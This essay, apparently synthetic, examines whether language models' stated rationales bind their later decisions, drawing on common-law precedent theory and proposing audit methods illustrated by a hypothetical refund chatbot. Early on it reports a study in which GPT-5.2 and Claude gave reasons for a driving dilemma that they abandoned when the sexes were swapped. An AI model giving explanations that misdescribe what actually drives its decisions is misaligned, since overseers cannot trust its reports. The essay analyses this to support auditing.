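# Stated Rationales as Precedents: Whether an AI's Reasons Bind Its Later Decisions, and How to Test It

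## What it means for a stated reason to bind a later decision

A rationale is the reason that a judge, an official or a machine gives for a decision, whether or not that reason caused the decision. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, later courts must decide similar cases consistently with a court's rationale. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now judge cases too, such as whether a patient probably has heart disease or whether an employee is about to quit, and they give a rationale on request. People who read a rationale tend to assume that the model will apply the same reason to the next similar case. Researchers can test that assumption, but a reason can "bind" the next case in several senses, and a model may pass a test of one sense and fail a test of another.

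Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put a series of dilemmas about self-driving cars to eighteen language models. In one of them, a car that continues ahead will hit a concrete barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women of the same occupations who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose to continue ahead. It explained that the same number die either way and that keeping the current trajectory is "generally preferred over swerving" into a crossing. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so that the women sat in the car and the men were on the crossing, and left everything else alone. GPT-5.2 swerved. Claude Opus 4.5, made by Anthropic, gave the same pair of answers, having appealed the first time to a "principle of not taking active measures" to harm others. (Mayne and colleagues credit that phrase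 to GPT-5.2 in their main text, but in their transcripts it is Claude's.)

GPT-5.2 may have appeared to break its own rule only by chance. Mayne and colleagues took a single answer to each question, and two single answers can differ randomly on a close call, meaning a case that a model decides both ways when asked repeatedly. If the flip recurred, there would still be three possible complaints against GPT-5.2.

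A reason binds *predictively* when an observer who knows it can predict later decisions better than an observer who does not. GPT-5.2's reason did not bind in this sense. Mayne and colleagues used five other models as observers, and after reading the explanation, all five wrongly predicted that GPT-5.2 would stay on course.

Another is that the reason did not cause the model's decision. A reason binds *causally* when the reason itself, or the consideration it describes, produces the later decisions. The evidence that GPT-5.2's reason did not do this is weaker than it looks, because staying on course also spared the women in the original dilemma, and the two conflicted only in the swapped version. A model with a real but weak preference for staying on course and a stronger one for sparing women would behave exactly as GPT-5.2 did. Its explanation would then be true but incomplete, because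 it would omit the preference that decided the swapped case.

The complaint could instead be that GPT-5.2 should have stuck to its reason. A reason binds *normatively* when the decider should either follow it or justify departing from it. Establishing that a reason binds a model in this sense requires an argument about what the model, or whoever runs it, owes to the people affected; experiments on its behaviour cannot establish it.

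Even when a rationale correctly predicts a later decision, it may not have caused it, because it may simply describe accurately how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues asked about a badly paid woman in her thirties who was new to an entry-level sales job, and both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that she would leave soon. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short tenure, and Sonnet on her low pay for her age and education. When the researchers gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the firm, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave, as their rationales implied. All five observers predicted both answers correctly when they used the model's own explanation. The rationales therefore bound predictively, as explanations in the study did to some degree on average. But this doesn't show that they caused the answers. The prompts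 asked for the explanation sometimes before the answer and sometimes after it, and an explanation written after an answer cannot have caused it.

Predicting a decision is also different from saying what the decision should be. Barber (2023), in *Why Precedent Works*, imagines a judge who belongs to an environmental pressure group. Her membership may help an observer predict how she will decide a pollution case, but it has no bearing on how she should decide it.

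Giving a reason does not always bind a person to act consistently with it later, although some theorists argue that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* notes that individuals do not normally treat a past decision as a commitment, and that they reopen the question if they come to doubt the decision. Courts do treat past decisions as commitments, and they have worked out in some detail what it takes for an earlier reason to bind them.

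### How precedent binds a court

A precedent is an earlier decision that bears on a later, similar case. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by things decided, courts must follow precedents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a common-law precedent partly *constitutes* the law, so a later court must follow it even when it thinks the earlier court was wrong. If a precedent were only evidence about the law, followed because the earlier judges were careful and probably right, a court with better evidence could drop it. Lower courts must follow precedents without exception. Most appeal courts must also follow their own past decisions, but they have a limited power to *overrule* one, which means removing its binding status because it was wrong.

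The only part of a judgment that binds later courts is the *ratio decidendi*, the reason for deciding, as distinct from *obiter dicta*, the remarks a judge makes in passing. Judgments rarely mark the boundary, and even when a judge spells out the ratio, later courts need not accept the wording. It is often hard to decide how general the ratio should be. In a Scottish case that reached the House of Lords, a woman said she had fallen ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that held a decomposing snail. The Lords ruled in 1932 that, on the facts she alleged, the manufacturer could owe her a duty to take care although the two had no contract. Those facts fit a rule about beverages, about anything people consume, or about any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. To choose among these rules, lawyers read the whole judgment and interpret its general language in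 light of its facts. *Stare Decisis* (1926), an article in the Canadian Bar Review, quotes Lord Halsbury's warning of 1901 that a judge's general expressions are not "expositions of the whole law".

A later court may also *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Suppose a trustee, who holds property for someone else's benefit, wrongfully gives it away. A court rules that whoever (i) receives trust property (ii) through a breach of trust and (iii) without paying for it must give it back. In a later case, all three conditions hold, but the recipient has since pledged the property as security for a loan. The later court may let her keep it by ruling that a recipient who meets all three conditions *and* has relied on the gift to her detriment need not return it. Two formal limits apply: the new ruling must retain every factor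 in the old ratio, and it must give the same result in the old case. A later court must therefore either follow a precedent or distinguish it.

The ratio of GPT-5.2's original answer would be something like a rule that the car should stay on course where equal numbers die and swerving would send it into pedestrians. A narrower rule for the swapped case might be that the car should swerve where those conditions hold but the pedestrians are men and the passengers women. This rule keeps the old conditions and gives the same result in the original case, so it meets the two formal limits on distinguishing. The added fact is the problem, because few people would defend sex as a ground for choosing who dies, and GPT-5.2 itself wrote in its answer to another dilemma from the same study that "gender should be irrelevant to the decision algorithm".

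So the formal rules do not settle which differences matter. Barber illustrates this with *Gilham v Ministry of Justice* (2019), in which the UK Supreme Court held that a district judge counted as a "worker" under the employment law that protects whistleblowers. Every competent lawyer can see that her name and sex are not part of the ratio. It is less clear whether it mattered that she was a *district* judge. Barber thinks lawyers sort such facts using shared moral beliefs about what the law is for, and that they would often struggle to explain how they do it.

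### The realist challenge

All of this assumes that the ratio influences how courts actually decide. Some American judges and law professors, the legal realists and their forerunner Oliver Wendell Holmes, doubted that it does.

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes, who later sat on the US Supreme Court, described the study of law as the study of prediction. He took the viewpoint of a "bad man" who cares nothing for legal principles and wants only to know what the courts will do to him. Such a man should not put much trust in the logic of judicial opinions, because "you can give any conclusion a logical form." A judge can always read an unstated condition into a contract, and does so because of some view about policy or community practice that the judge may never have put into words. If plausible reasoning is available for either result, its presence in an opinion is weak evidence that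 it led the judge to that result.

Herman Oliphant's *A Return to Stare Decisis* (1928) made a more specific accusation about promises not to compete. Courts wrote as if one general doctrine governed all such promises, and under that doctrine the results looked erratic. Oliphant sorted the cases by their facts and found that courts found ways to enforce a business seller's promise not to compete with the buyer, and to strike down an employee's promise not to compete with a former employer. Leiter (2006), a philosopher of law, describes this as the typical realist inquiry and counts Karl Llewellyn's work on New York sales cases as another example. According to *Toward a Naturalized Jurisprudence*, Llewellyn, Oliphant, Jerome Frank and the other realists shared one descriptive claim, that "judges respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts". On that view, judges' decisions follow patterns,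 but the official reasons describe those patterns poorly.

In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Joseph Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, admitted that in hard cases he went through all the material, brooded, and waited for a hunch. He supplied the reasoning afterwards, in the opinion, to make the result acceptable to critics. He recalled a patent case in which one of the lawyers approved of hunches and the other was impatient with them. Hutcheson got his hunch, found that the patent was valid and infringed, and then wrote an opinion with so much legal reasoning that both lawyers accepted it.

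Frank, in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930), extended Hutcheson's account to all judges and added evidence. His best example, borrowed from a study by a Professor Tulin, concerns drunk drivers who ran people down. Courts in states such as Iowa held that this could not be "assault with intent to kill" without proof of an actual purpose to kill, while courts in states such as Georgia held that recklessness was enough. But Iowa's penalty for reckless driving was heavy and Georgia's was light, so drivers received much the same punishment in both places despite the contradictory opinions. Frank also cited figures on New York City magistrates between 1914 and 1916. One discharged only one of 546 defendants charged with intoxication, while another found 531 of 673 not guilty.

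Assuming that the magistrates saw a similar mix of defendants, their figures show that the identity of the judge predicted the outcome. They do not show that any magistrate departed from his own reasons, since a magistrate who convicts nearly every drunk and one who acquits most of them can both be consistent. Tulin's comparison is closer to a test of whether reasons bind, because it sets the stated reason against a factor that the opinions did not mention. But Tulin interpreted the pattern after the fact, and the comparison does not establish that the judges had the penalties in mind.

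If Hutcheson's confession is right, his opinions did not cause his decisions, but they could still have been useful for predicting the next one. An experienced judge's hunches may repeatedly respond to the same features of a case, and the opinion may name those features correctly even though it came later. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats good intuition as a skill that repeatedly leads to the right path. Oliphant, unlike Hutcheson, attacked the predictive value of official reasons, and he did so by producing a rule that predicted better.

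### The formalist reply

The view under attack is usually called formalism. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* separates a crude version, in which judges mechanically apply given law to the facts, from a more serious one, in which they apply an intellectual method adopted on politically neutral grounds. An article on the legal site Mondaq recalls two of formalism's defenders: Alexander Hamilton, who claimed that the judiciary has "neither force nor will, but merely judgment", and John Roberts, who compared a Supreme Court justice to an umpire calling balls and strikes. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, traces the academic version to Christopher Columbus Langdell, a nineteenth-century dean of Harvard Law School, who held that lawyers can determine the answers to legal questions without borrowing from other disciplines. Etchemendy argues that part of this orthodoxy survives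 the realists' criticism, and treats whether the law contains an answer as a separate question from whether anyone can find it.

A formalist can grant Hutcheson nearly all his facts. As Hutcheson himself pointed out, mathematicians guess theorems before they prove them, and nobody thinks less of the proof. The purpose of a judicial opinion is to test whether a result can stand, wherever the idea for it came from. Frank conceded that a judge who cannot find acceptable premises for a conclusion will, unless "arbitrary or mad", give it up and look for another, and that legal rules help judges to check their hunches. If so, reasons do have a causal role, because they filter out results that nobody could justify, even if they never suggest a result.

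The realists' conclusions also depend on which cases they looked at. Hutcheson waited for hunches in difficult cases and decided plain ones more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. Plain cases rarely produce memorable opinions, so a reader of opinions will underestimate how often a rule settles the case.

A rationale can also bind people other than its author. Even if an opinion is pure rationalisation, once it is in the law reports the next judge must follow or distinguish it, whatever her own hunches. Barber finds it puzzling that this works. A judge who wants to escape a precedent can shade the facts, recite one rule while covertly applying another, misread the old case or ignore it, and little will happen to her. Yet lawyers and judges experience precedent as coercive. Barber's explanation is that judges belong to professional groups with shared expectations about what counts as a good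 legal argument, and they care what those groups think of them.

The two camps disagree about how much the filter removes. If Holmes was right that any conclusion can be given a logical form, it removes almost nothing, and an observer learns little from the stated reason. If professional standards rule out most results in most cases, an observer learns a lot from the stated reason, even when the judge reached the result by instinct. This is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between courts and between areas of law. The answer would not settle the normative question of how judges should decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* associates realism with the proposal to replace normative theories of adjudication with empirical ones, but a proposal to study what judges do does not refute a claim about what they should do.

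### How an earlier reason can reach a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and normally keeps fixed while people use the model. The model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and then the model runs again on the longer text. The decision and the rationale are both generated this way, as parts of the same text.

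The order of the rationale and the decision therefore matters. If the rationale comes first, the model has it as input when it computes the decision, so the rationale can influence the decision but may not. If the decision comes first, the model writes the rationale with the verdict already in its input, which is the order Hutcheson described. Many recent models also write long working before they answer, often hidden from the user, and the short rationale the user reads may be a later account of that working.

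A conversation does not change a model's weights, so nothing in the model records that it decided a case, or why. A judge who forgets a decision can look it up in the law reports, but a model starting a new conversation has only its weights and whatever text someone gives it.

So an earlier reason has only three routes to a later decision. First, the two cases may come up in the same conversation, so that the old rationale is still in the text the model is working from. Second, someone may have stored the old decision and may show it to the model again. An operator can keep a file of past rulings and insert the relevant ones into each prompt, and the "memory" features of chatbots work in broadly this way. Third, the only link may be the model's weights, where the dispositions that shaped the old decision and its rationale also shape the new decision.

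When the weights are the only link between an old rationale and a new decision, the decision would have been the same had the model never written the rationale. The rationale is at best evidence of the dispositions behind both decisions, and it can bind only predictively. A partial exception is that a developer may train a model further on its own past transcripts, in which case old reasons help to form new dispositions. A rationale in the conversation or in a stored record can affect the new decision because the model can respond to it. It also makes most sense in these cases to say that a model *ought* to follow an earlier ruling. A model can hardly be at fault for ignoring a decision that nobody showed it, and any duty of consistency would seem to fall first on the people who could have supplied the record.

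Mayne and colleagues gave the model each dilemma as a separate question, so GPT-5.2's earlier ruling was not in the prompt when it swerved. GPT-5.2 failed to describe its own behavior accurately, but the experiment did not test what the model would have done with that ruling in the prompt.

The comparison with a court also fails on timing. Precedent depends on one case being decided before another, but a popular model runs as many copies at once, and two of them may decide similar cases in opposite ways in the same second. Differences of temperament may have explained such splits among Frank's magistrates, but the copies share their weights, so their splits come from random sampling or from differences in what each user typed.

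No copy of a model ranks above another, either. When two lower courts disagree, a higher court can settle the question, and its ruling binds them both. A developer can retrain a model or rewrite its standing instructions, and an operator can appoint someone to review its decisions, but a reviewer's ruling affects the other copies only if someone adds it to their prompts. The professional pressure Barber describes is also missing, because a model has no standing among colleagues to protect. Training may have some of the same effect, but it happens before the case arises.

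Replacement is perhaps the most serious difference between judges and models for anyone who relies on past consistency. A judge's successor inherits the case reports and the duty to follow them. A new version of a model has different weights, and it may lack the dispositions that made the old version's rationales good predictors of its decisions. A stored record of those rationales survives, but someone has to test how the new version responds to it.

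An auditor can run experiments on a model that Oliphant and Tulin could not run on judges. They had to rely on the disputes that litigants happened to bring, each decided once, and could not ask a judge to start again. An auditor can put the same case to a model fifty times, then change one fact and put it fifty times more.

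## Turning a rationale into a rule that can be tested

An auditor who wants to test a model's rationale first has to obtain one, and asking for it can change the decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in three fairly small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 14B, Phi-4 14B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered questionnaires about affordable housing that might be built an eighth of a mile or two miles from home, playing an American with a given party and housing situation, such as a Republican with a mortgage. The researchers ran 90 questionnaires in three formats: the choice alone, the choice followed by a brief explanation, and the explanation followed by the choice. They compared the answers to four questions, on whether the respondent supported each project and how the respondent would vote on it, which made 360 comparisons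 for each model and each position of the explanation.

When the models explained before choosing, their choices differed from those they made without explaining in 20.6% of comparisons for Qwen, 29.7% for Phi and 35.3% for Gemma. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, because each answer came from a separate run with some randomness. The runs where the models chose first and explained afterward give a rough idea of how many. In those runs, choices still differed from those made without explaining in 3.6% of comparisons for Qwen, 20.6% for Phi and 1.4% for Gemma. So explaining first probably had a large effect on Gemma and a moderate one on Qwen, while much of Phi's disagreement may be noise. On a four-point scale, Gemma's average score also fell by 0.36 points and Qwen's by 0.16. Phi's hardly moved, because about as many of its answers became more supportive as became less supportive.

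The order also affected the content of the explanations. When the explanation came before the decision, the share of explanations that mentioned distance was 32 percentage points higher for Qwen, 34 for Phi and 14 for Gemma. An auditor who reruns logged cases with the explanation first, to find the reasons for the old decisions, may therefore attach reasons that never accompanied those decisions.

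Courts require judges to give reasons partly in the hope that writing them will change the decisions. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four experiments on whether having to give reasons affects people's willingness to depart from a legal rule in hard cases, where the rule conflicts with fairness to the parties. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, then compared laypeople and legal professionals with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, over about 50,000 decisions. They found that requiring reasons had little effect on the models, in contrast to the people.

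For people, the benefit of writing down reasons may come from the extra thinking. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, found that a biasing stimulus had less influence on Chinese judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding, but that a compulsory pause for deliberation had a similar effect. Katz, in *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, counts Liu's study and the 2025 experiments with Zamir among the studies that show ways to reduce bias.

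The two results on models come from very different tasks, so they may not contradict each other. When Katz and Zamir's models were told to follow the law, considerations of justice had little effect on their answers, which varied far less than people's did. If a model applies a clear rule almost every time, asking it for reasons can't change its answers much. The housing questionnaire gave models a role to play and a four-point scale, but no rule. The models also differed in size. An auditor can't assume that either result holds for a new system and has to measure the effect there.

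The safest course is to record decisions in the order the deployed system produces them. If the system gives no reasons, the auditor can wait for the decision and then ask for the reason in a new message. Saying in the opening prompt that an explanation will be required might influence the decision, but a request made afterwards cannot. The drawback is that a reason given afterwards cannot have produced the decision. If the auditor has to ask in advance, it is worth running a sample of cases once with the request and twice without it, because the two runs without it show how much the answers vary by chance.

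Repeated runs may also produce different reasons for the same result. Suppose a model refuses a request in all fifty runs, citing one ground in thirty and another in the other twenty. No single rationale then describes how the model decides such cases. If a real person received one of those answers, the auditor should test the rationale it gave and report how often each ground appeared across the runs.

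According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical common-law judgment has five parts: the facts, the disputed question of law, the reasoning, the ruling that resolves the question, and the result. With a model's decision, the facts are in the prompt, and the answer contains the result and a sentence or two of reasoning. The ruling, a general proposition that connects facts of this kind with results of this kind, is usually missing. Someone has to supply it before testing whether the model follows it.

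### Finding the ruling

In a hypothetical case, a shop lets a language model decide refund requests. A long-time customer wants a refund for a lamp with a cracked shade. She has opened the package, and she reported the crack 45 days after delivery, although the shop asks customers to report faults within 30. The model refuses "because the fault was reported late".

In the 1890s Eugene Wambaugh, a Harvard law professor, gave students a test for whether a case is a precedent for a given proposition. The student writes down the proposition, reverses its meaning, and asks whether the court could have reached the same decision if it had believed the reversed version. If it could, the case is not a precedent for the original proposition. For the lamp, the proposition might be that a customer who reports a fault late gets no refund, and the reversed version that late reporting makes no difference.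 If the shop also refuses refunds on opened packages, the model could still have refused under the reversed version, so lateness fails the test even though it is the only reason the model gave. A proposition about opened packages also fails, because lateness would still have been enough to refuse the refund. The test therefore finds no ratio in a decision with two sufficient grounds, which is a well-known weakness.

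An auditor could carry out the inversion literally, by adding a line to the shop's terms stating that late reports do not matter and checking whether the model still refuses. This is a good test of what caused the refusal, but a poor way to decide what the rationale means. If the auditor infers the rule from the model's behaviour and then checks that behaviour against the rule, the model will look more consistent than it is.

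The jurist Arthur Goodhart argued in 1930 that lawyers should find the ratio by combining the decision with the facts that the judge treated as material. They should not look for it in the court's reasoning or in the rule as the court words it, since either may be mistaken or far too wide. Facts that the judge expressly calls material count as material, while details of person, time, place and amount normally do not, unless the judge indicates otherwise.

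This method suits models in one respect, because the auditor knows exactly which facts the model had, while a reader of law reports knows only the facts the judge chose to recite. But the model's reason is six words long. A judge who writes ten pages about a lamp without mentioning the opened package has probably dismissed it, whereas a model that writes one short clause may have dismissed the package or relied on it without saying so.

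People can agree that a fact is material and still describe it in several ways. Oliphant made this point in a 1928 article. In his example, a father persuades his daughter to break her promise to marry a man, and a court holds that the father is not liable to him. The facts and the result fit each of these rules: fathers may do this to daughters, parents may do it to children, anyone may do it when the promise is to marry, or anyone may induce anyone to break any promise.

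Julius Stone pressed the objection against Goodhart in 1959, using the case of the snail in the ginger beer. A lawyer can describe the snail and the manufacturer, as well as the bottle, more or less generally. The snail might be any noxious object, and the manufacturer might be anyone who handles goods for reward. If each of the three can be described at five levels of generality, the case already supports 125 different rules. Goodhart's instruction to find the material facts gives no way to choose among them. Reading the whole judgment usually narrows the choice, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that in some cases nobody can give a very precise account of the ruling.

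The refusal of the lamp refund supports at least three rules:

- On a narrow reading, the model refuses a refund when the customer reported the fault late and has also opened the package.
- On a middle reading, the model refuses a refund when the customer reported the fault late.
- On a broad reading, the model refuses any remedy to a customer who has missed any of the shop's deadlines, so that a late request for a repair or an exchange fails too.

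The middle reading fits the words best, because the model mentioned lateness without qualification and did not mention the package, repairs or other deadlines. The argument for the narrow reading is that nobody would expect a short message to a customer to list everything that mattered, as a court judgment might. The broad reading would need further support, such as a remark by the model that deadlines exist to be fair to everyone.

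### Rules, results and reasons

The wording of a ruling does not settle how much force it has. On the strictest view, which legal theorists call the *rule model*, a ruling works like a clause in a statute. Once the AI has ruled that late reporters get no refund, it must refuse every late reporter, whatever the other facts of the case, unless someone with authority changes the rule.

The philosopher John Horty has formalized two less rigid accounts, the *result model* and the *reason model*. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) applies this line of work to machine-learning classifiers that predict court decisions. Both accounts describe a case by its *factors*, facts that each favour one side. In the lamp case, the factors for the shop are *late* and *opened*, and the factors for the customer are *faulty* and *loyal*. Let $X_s$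 and $X_c$ be the sets of factors for the shop and the customer in the decided case, and let $Y_s$ and $Y_c$ be the corresponding sets in a new case.

The result model disregards the stated reason. It requires the same result only where the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. After a refusal in the first case, the model must refuse in the new one if

$$X_s \subseteq Y_s \quad \text{and} \quad Y_c \subseteq X_c.$$

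The new case must contain every factor that favoured the shop in the first case, and no factor favouring the customer that was absent from it. A new customer who is not loyal and reports a cracked lamp late, with the package opened, must therefore be denied a refund, because the first customer was denied one despite being loyal.

The reason model also takes account of $R$, the factors that the decider gave as the reason. Here $R$ contains only *late*. By refusing for that reason, the model implies that lateness outweighs everything on the customer's side, or $X_c < R$. Some other rankings follow from this one. Adding further factors for the shop to $R$ cannot make the shop's side weaker, and removing factors from $X_c$ cannot make the customer's side stronger. So for any set $A$ of shop factors and any set $B$ of customer factors,

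$$B < A \quad \text{whenever} \quad R \subseteq A \ \text{ and } \ B \subseteq X_c.$$

This is the priority ordering that the decision implies. A collection of decisions is *consistent* if it never implies both $B < A$ and $A < B$ for the same two sets. A new decision respects the earlier ones if adding it and its reason keeps the collection consistent. The model must therefore refuse in a new case if $R \subseteq Y_s$ and $Y_c \subseteq X_c$. This is the result model's condition with $R$ in place of $X_s$, which is the only change that the rationale adds to the outcome.

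The result model and the reason model give different answers when a new case is slightly weaker for the shop. Suppose a second loyal customer reports a cracked lamp late, but the crack shows through the clear packaging and she has never opened it. The result model leaves the decision open because the shop has lost a factor in its favour. The reason model requires a refusal because lateness was the only stated reason for the first refusal and no new factor favours the customer. If the AI grants the refund "because the lamp is faulty and the customer is loyal", it ranks *faulty* and *loyal* together above *late*. The first decision ranked them below *late*, so the two decisions are inconsistent.

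A third customer is in the same position as the first, except that the shop's helpline told her to wait for a replacement shade before reporting anything. The model grants the refund "because our helpline told the customer to wait", which ranks the bad advice above lateness and an opened package. This is consistent with the first decision, which involved no bad advice and so implied nothing about how to rank it. A refusal would also have been consistent, because a new factor on the customer's side leaves the model free to decide either way.

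The reason for the new decision matters too. If the model had granted the third refund because the lamp was faulty and the customer loyal, it would have contradicted its first decision, in which lateness outweighed those two factors. The bad advice could make the two decisions consistent only if the model relied on it. An auditor who records whether each later request succeeded, but not why, will miss this kind of inconsistency.

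On the middle reading, the first refusal has these consequences for later requests:

| Later request | Result model | Reason model | Rule model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late, opened; faulty, new customer | Must refuse | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| Late, unopened; faulty, loyal | Open | Must refuse | Must refuse |
| Late, opened; faulty, loyal, told to wait | Open | Open | Must refuse |
| On time, opened; faulty, loyal | Open | Open | Open |

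Counting the combinations of factors that one decision settles gives a rough measure of how much each model constrains later decisions. The four original factors and the helpline's advice can be present or absent in 32 combinations. One refusal settles four of them under the result model, eight under the reason model and sixteen under the rule model. In general, if $n$ factors supported the shop and the decider gave $k$ of them as the reason, the reason model covers $2^{n-k}$ times as many combinations as the result model.

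Oddly, a fuller reason can commit the model to less. If the model had refused "because the fault was reported late and the package was opened", $R$ would contain both factors, and the reason model would require no more than the result model. The same is true on the narrow reading of the original rationale. But "and" could mean either that the two grounds were sufficient only together or that each would have been enough alone. If each was enough, the model has given two separate reasons, and each binds later cases without the other. Lawyers have the same difficulty with judgments that offer alternative grounds. When the wording leaves the meaning open, an auditor should treat the two as separate readings rather than guess which was meant.

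The reason model is the best default for most audits. The rule model would count the third refund as a breach, although a court that did the same thing would only be distinguishing its precedent. The rule model is appropriate where the shop's instructions allow no exceptions, or where the AI wrote that it never makes any. Under the result model, the rationale makes no difference, so a test built on it can't show whether the rationale binds. Such a test is still useful as a minimum check, because an AI that refuses one customer a refund and then grants one in a case at least as strong for the shop has contradicted itself, whatever reasons it gave.

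One weakness of the reason model is that it assumes the decider weighed every factor in the case, including those it did not mention. This is reasonable for a judge who has heard both lawyers, but a language model may have overlooked the customer's loyalty if it appeared in one line of a long account history. A rationale such as "although you are a loyal customer, the fault was reported late" shows that the model considered it. If the rationale has no such sentence, a cautious auditor can first check the predictions that rely only on factors the model mentioned.

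It is also easy to escape, because any new factor on the customer's side, however slight, releases the model, and real cases nearly always contain something new. Consistency does not settle whether the new factor is a good enough reason for an exception or merely a convenient one.

The formal definitions also don't resolve Oliphant's objection, because someone has to choose the factors before the definitions apply. Suppose a customer reported the fault in time but posted the lamp back after the returns deadline. The earlier refusal bears on her case if the factor is *missed a deadline*, but not if it is *reported the fault late*. The auditor also has to decide which side each fact favours. In the second customer's case, the unopened package counted only as the absence of a factor for the shop, but it might also favour her, since it suggests that she did not crack the lamp herself. If the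 auditor lists *unopened* as a factor for the customer, the reason model no longer requires a refusal.

This choice explains why the reason model can forbid an exception for late reports with unopened packages, even though that exception satisfies both formal limits on distinguishing. Horty requires every decision to rest on a factor that favours the winner, and the absence of a factor for the loser is not enough. He has proved that, with this requirement, the reason model and distinguishing within the two limits permit the same decisions.

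All of this starts from a single precedent, but a deployed model may produce thousands, and some will probably conflict before the test begins. Di Florio and colleagues illustrate the problem with two trade secret disputes. In the first, the plaintiff had taken measures to protect the secret but had also disclosed it to outsiders, and the product could be reverse engineered. The plaintiff won. In the second, the plaintiff had also taken protective measures and the product could also be reverse engineered, but the plaintiff had not disclosed the secret and the defendant had obtained it by deception. That plaintiff had the stronger case but lost. If a new dispute has all four features, the result model requires the plaintiff to win because of the first decision and the defendant to win because of the second.

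When precedents conflict, common-law systems can give priority to the higher court's more recent decision, but this doesn't work for copies of a single model. An auditor can instead search the record for conflicting pairs of decisions and rerun each case several times to see whether one of them was a close call that could have gone either way. If both decisions are stable, the conflict is a finding about the model. In either case, the auditor should not choose between the precedents by checking which one the model later followed.

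### Fixing the reading before the test

Suppose the model grants the second customer's refund. A critic will adopt the middle reading and call the decision a breach. A defender can adopt the narrow reading, under which the first refusal also depended on the opened package, and call the two decisions consistent. If the model had refused, the defender would have cited the middle reading as evidence that it keeps to its reasons. With enough levels of generality to choose from, either side can find a reading that fits almost any later decision, so an auditor has to choose the reading before seeing that decision. Experimenters deal with a similar temptation by pre-registering their studies, filing their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect the data. Katz and Zamir did this for their 2025 experiments, and an auditor can do the same with a rationale.

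For the lamp, the auditor might write that the model will refuse a refund whenever a customer reports a fault more than 30 days after delivery, unless a factor absent from the first case favours the customer. The auditor would list *late* and *opened* as factors for the shop and *faulty* and *loyal* as factors for the customer, and note that an unopened package favours neither side. The auditor would also name in advance the new facts that would count for the customer, such as bad advice from the shop, and specify that the prediction covers refunds and not repairs.

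The 30-day limit comes from the shop's terms, not the rationale. If the shop had set no limit, "late" would be much harder to apply. A refusal at 45 days would support predicting a refusal for an otherwise identical request at 60 days, because the longer delay strengthens the shop's case. It would not support a prediction about a request at 20 days. To test requests between 20 and 45 days, an auditor would first need other evidence of what the model counted as late.

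Whoever decides how to read the rationale should see it and the facts, but none of the later decisions. Ideally, two or three people do this independently and compare their readings. If they agree, the reading is probably one that an ordinary customer would share. If they disagree, the auditor can test each reading and report the results separately. An accusation that the model broke its own rule is most secure when it holds on the narrow reading too. The auditor can also ask the model what it meant, record the answer and test it as a further reading, but that answer is a new rationale, produced by a new request, and may be no better a guide than the original.

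Some rationales never produce a rule. If the model had refused "in view of all the circumstances", a careful reader could not tell which later customers should also be refused. The rationale names no factor, so $R$ is empty and the reason model cannot be applied. Under the result model, the decision still implies that a later customer whose case is no better than the first one's should be refused. But that prediction does not depend on the stated reason, and the auditor should record that the reason contains no testable commitment.

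Other rationales are vague only in borderline cases. "The fault was reported unreasonably late" doesn't specify a number of days, but it identifies the relevant factor and excludes others, such as the customer's tone. The auditor can test it on delays that nobody would call reasonable and leave out the doubtful ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes similarly vague judgments, in which the court gives examples of a category but no general description of it. A rule drawn from such a judgment covers the examples and whatever closely resembles them.

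Vague rationales should not count as passes. A model that justified every refusal by citing "all the circumstances" could never contradict its stated reasons, so an audit that counted only contradictions would rank it above a model that gave specific reasons and broke one in twenty of them. The auditor should therefore report both the share of rationales that yielded a testable rule and the share of those rules that the model later followed.

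## Setting up a rival prediction: what political scientists learned from courts

A model could follow its stated rule in every later case without being influenced by it, and so could a judge. Suppose a judge who distrusts the police joins a ruling that officers need a warrant to search a parked car, and for the next twenty years she votes to exclude evidence found without one. Her votes agree with the precedent, but she would probably have cast them even if her court had never decided the first case. To learn whether the precedent influenced her, a researcher needs a *rival prediction*, an estimate of how she would have voted if it had no influence. The informative cases are those where the rival prediction differs from the vote the precedent requires.

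Political scientists have worked on this problem for decades, mostly using votes from the US Supreme Court. Many of them defend the *attitudinal model*, a theory descended from legal realism, which holds that judges vote according to their policy preferences and that precedent has little effect on them. Its proponents argue that Supreme Court justices are especially free to vote this way because they face no elections and sit at the top of the federal courts (Bartels 2009, *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*). Lower-court judges have less freedom, so a result about the justices may not hold for them.

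### Following the dissenters

In 1996 Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth published a simple test. They looked at how justices who had dissented from a landmark decision voted in its *progeny*, the later cases on the same issue. A dissent shows what a justice thought the right result was when the Court set the precedent. For example, *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires the police to warn suspects of their rights before questioning them in custody. If a justice who dissented from *Miranda* later has to decide whether a jury may hear a confession obtained without that warning, the precedent predicts a vote to keep it out, and the justice's earlier view predicts a vote to let it in.

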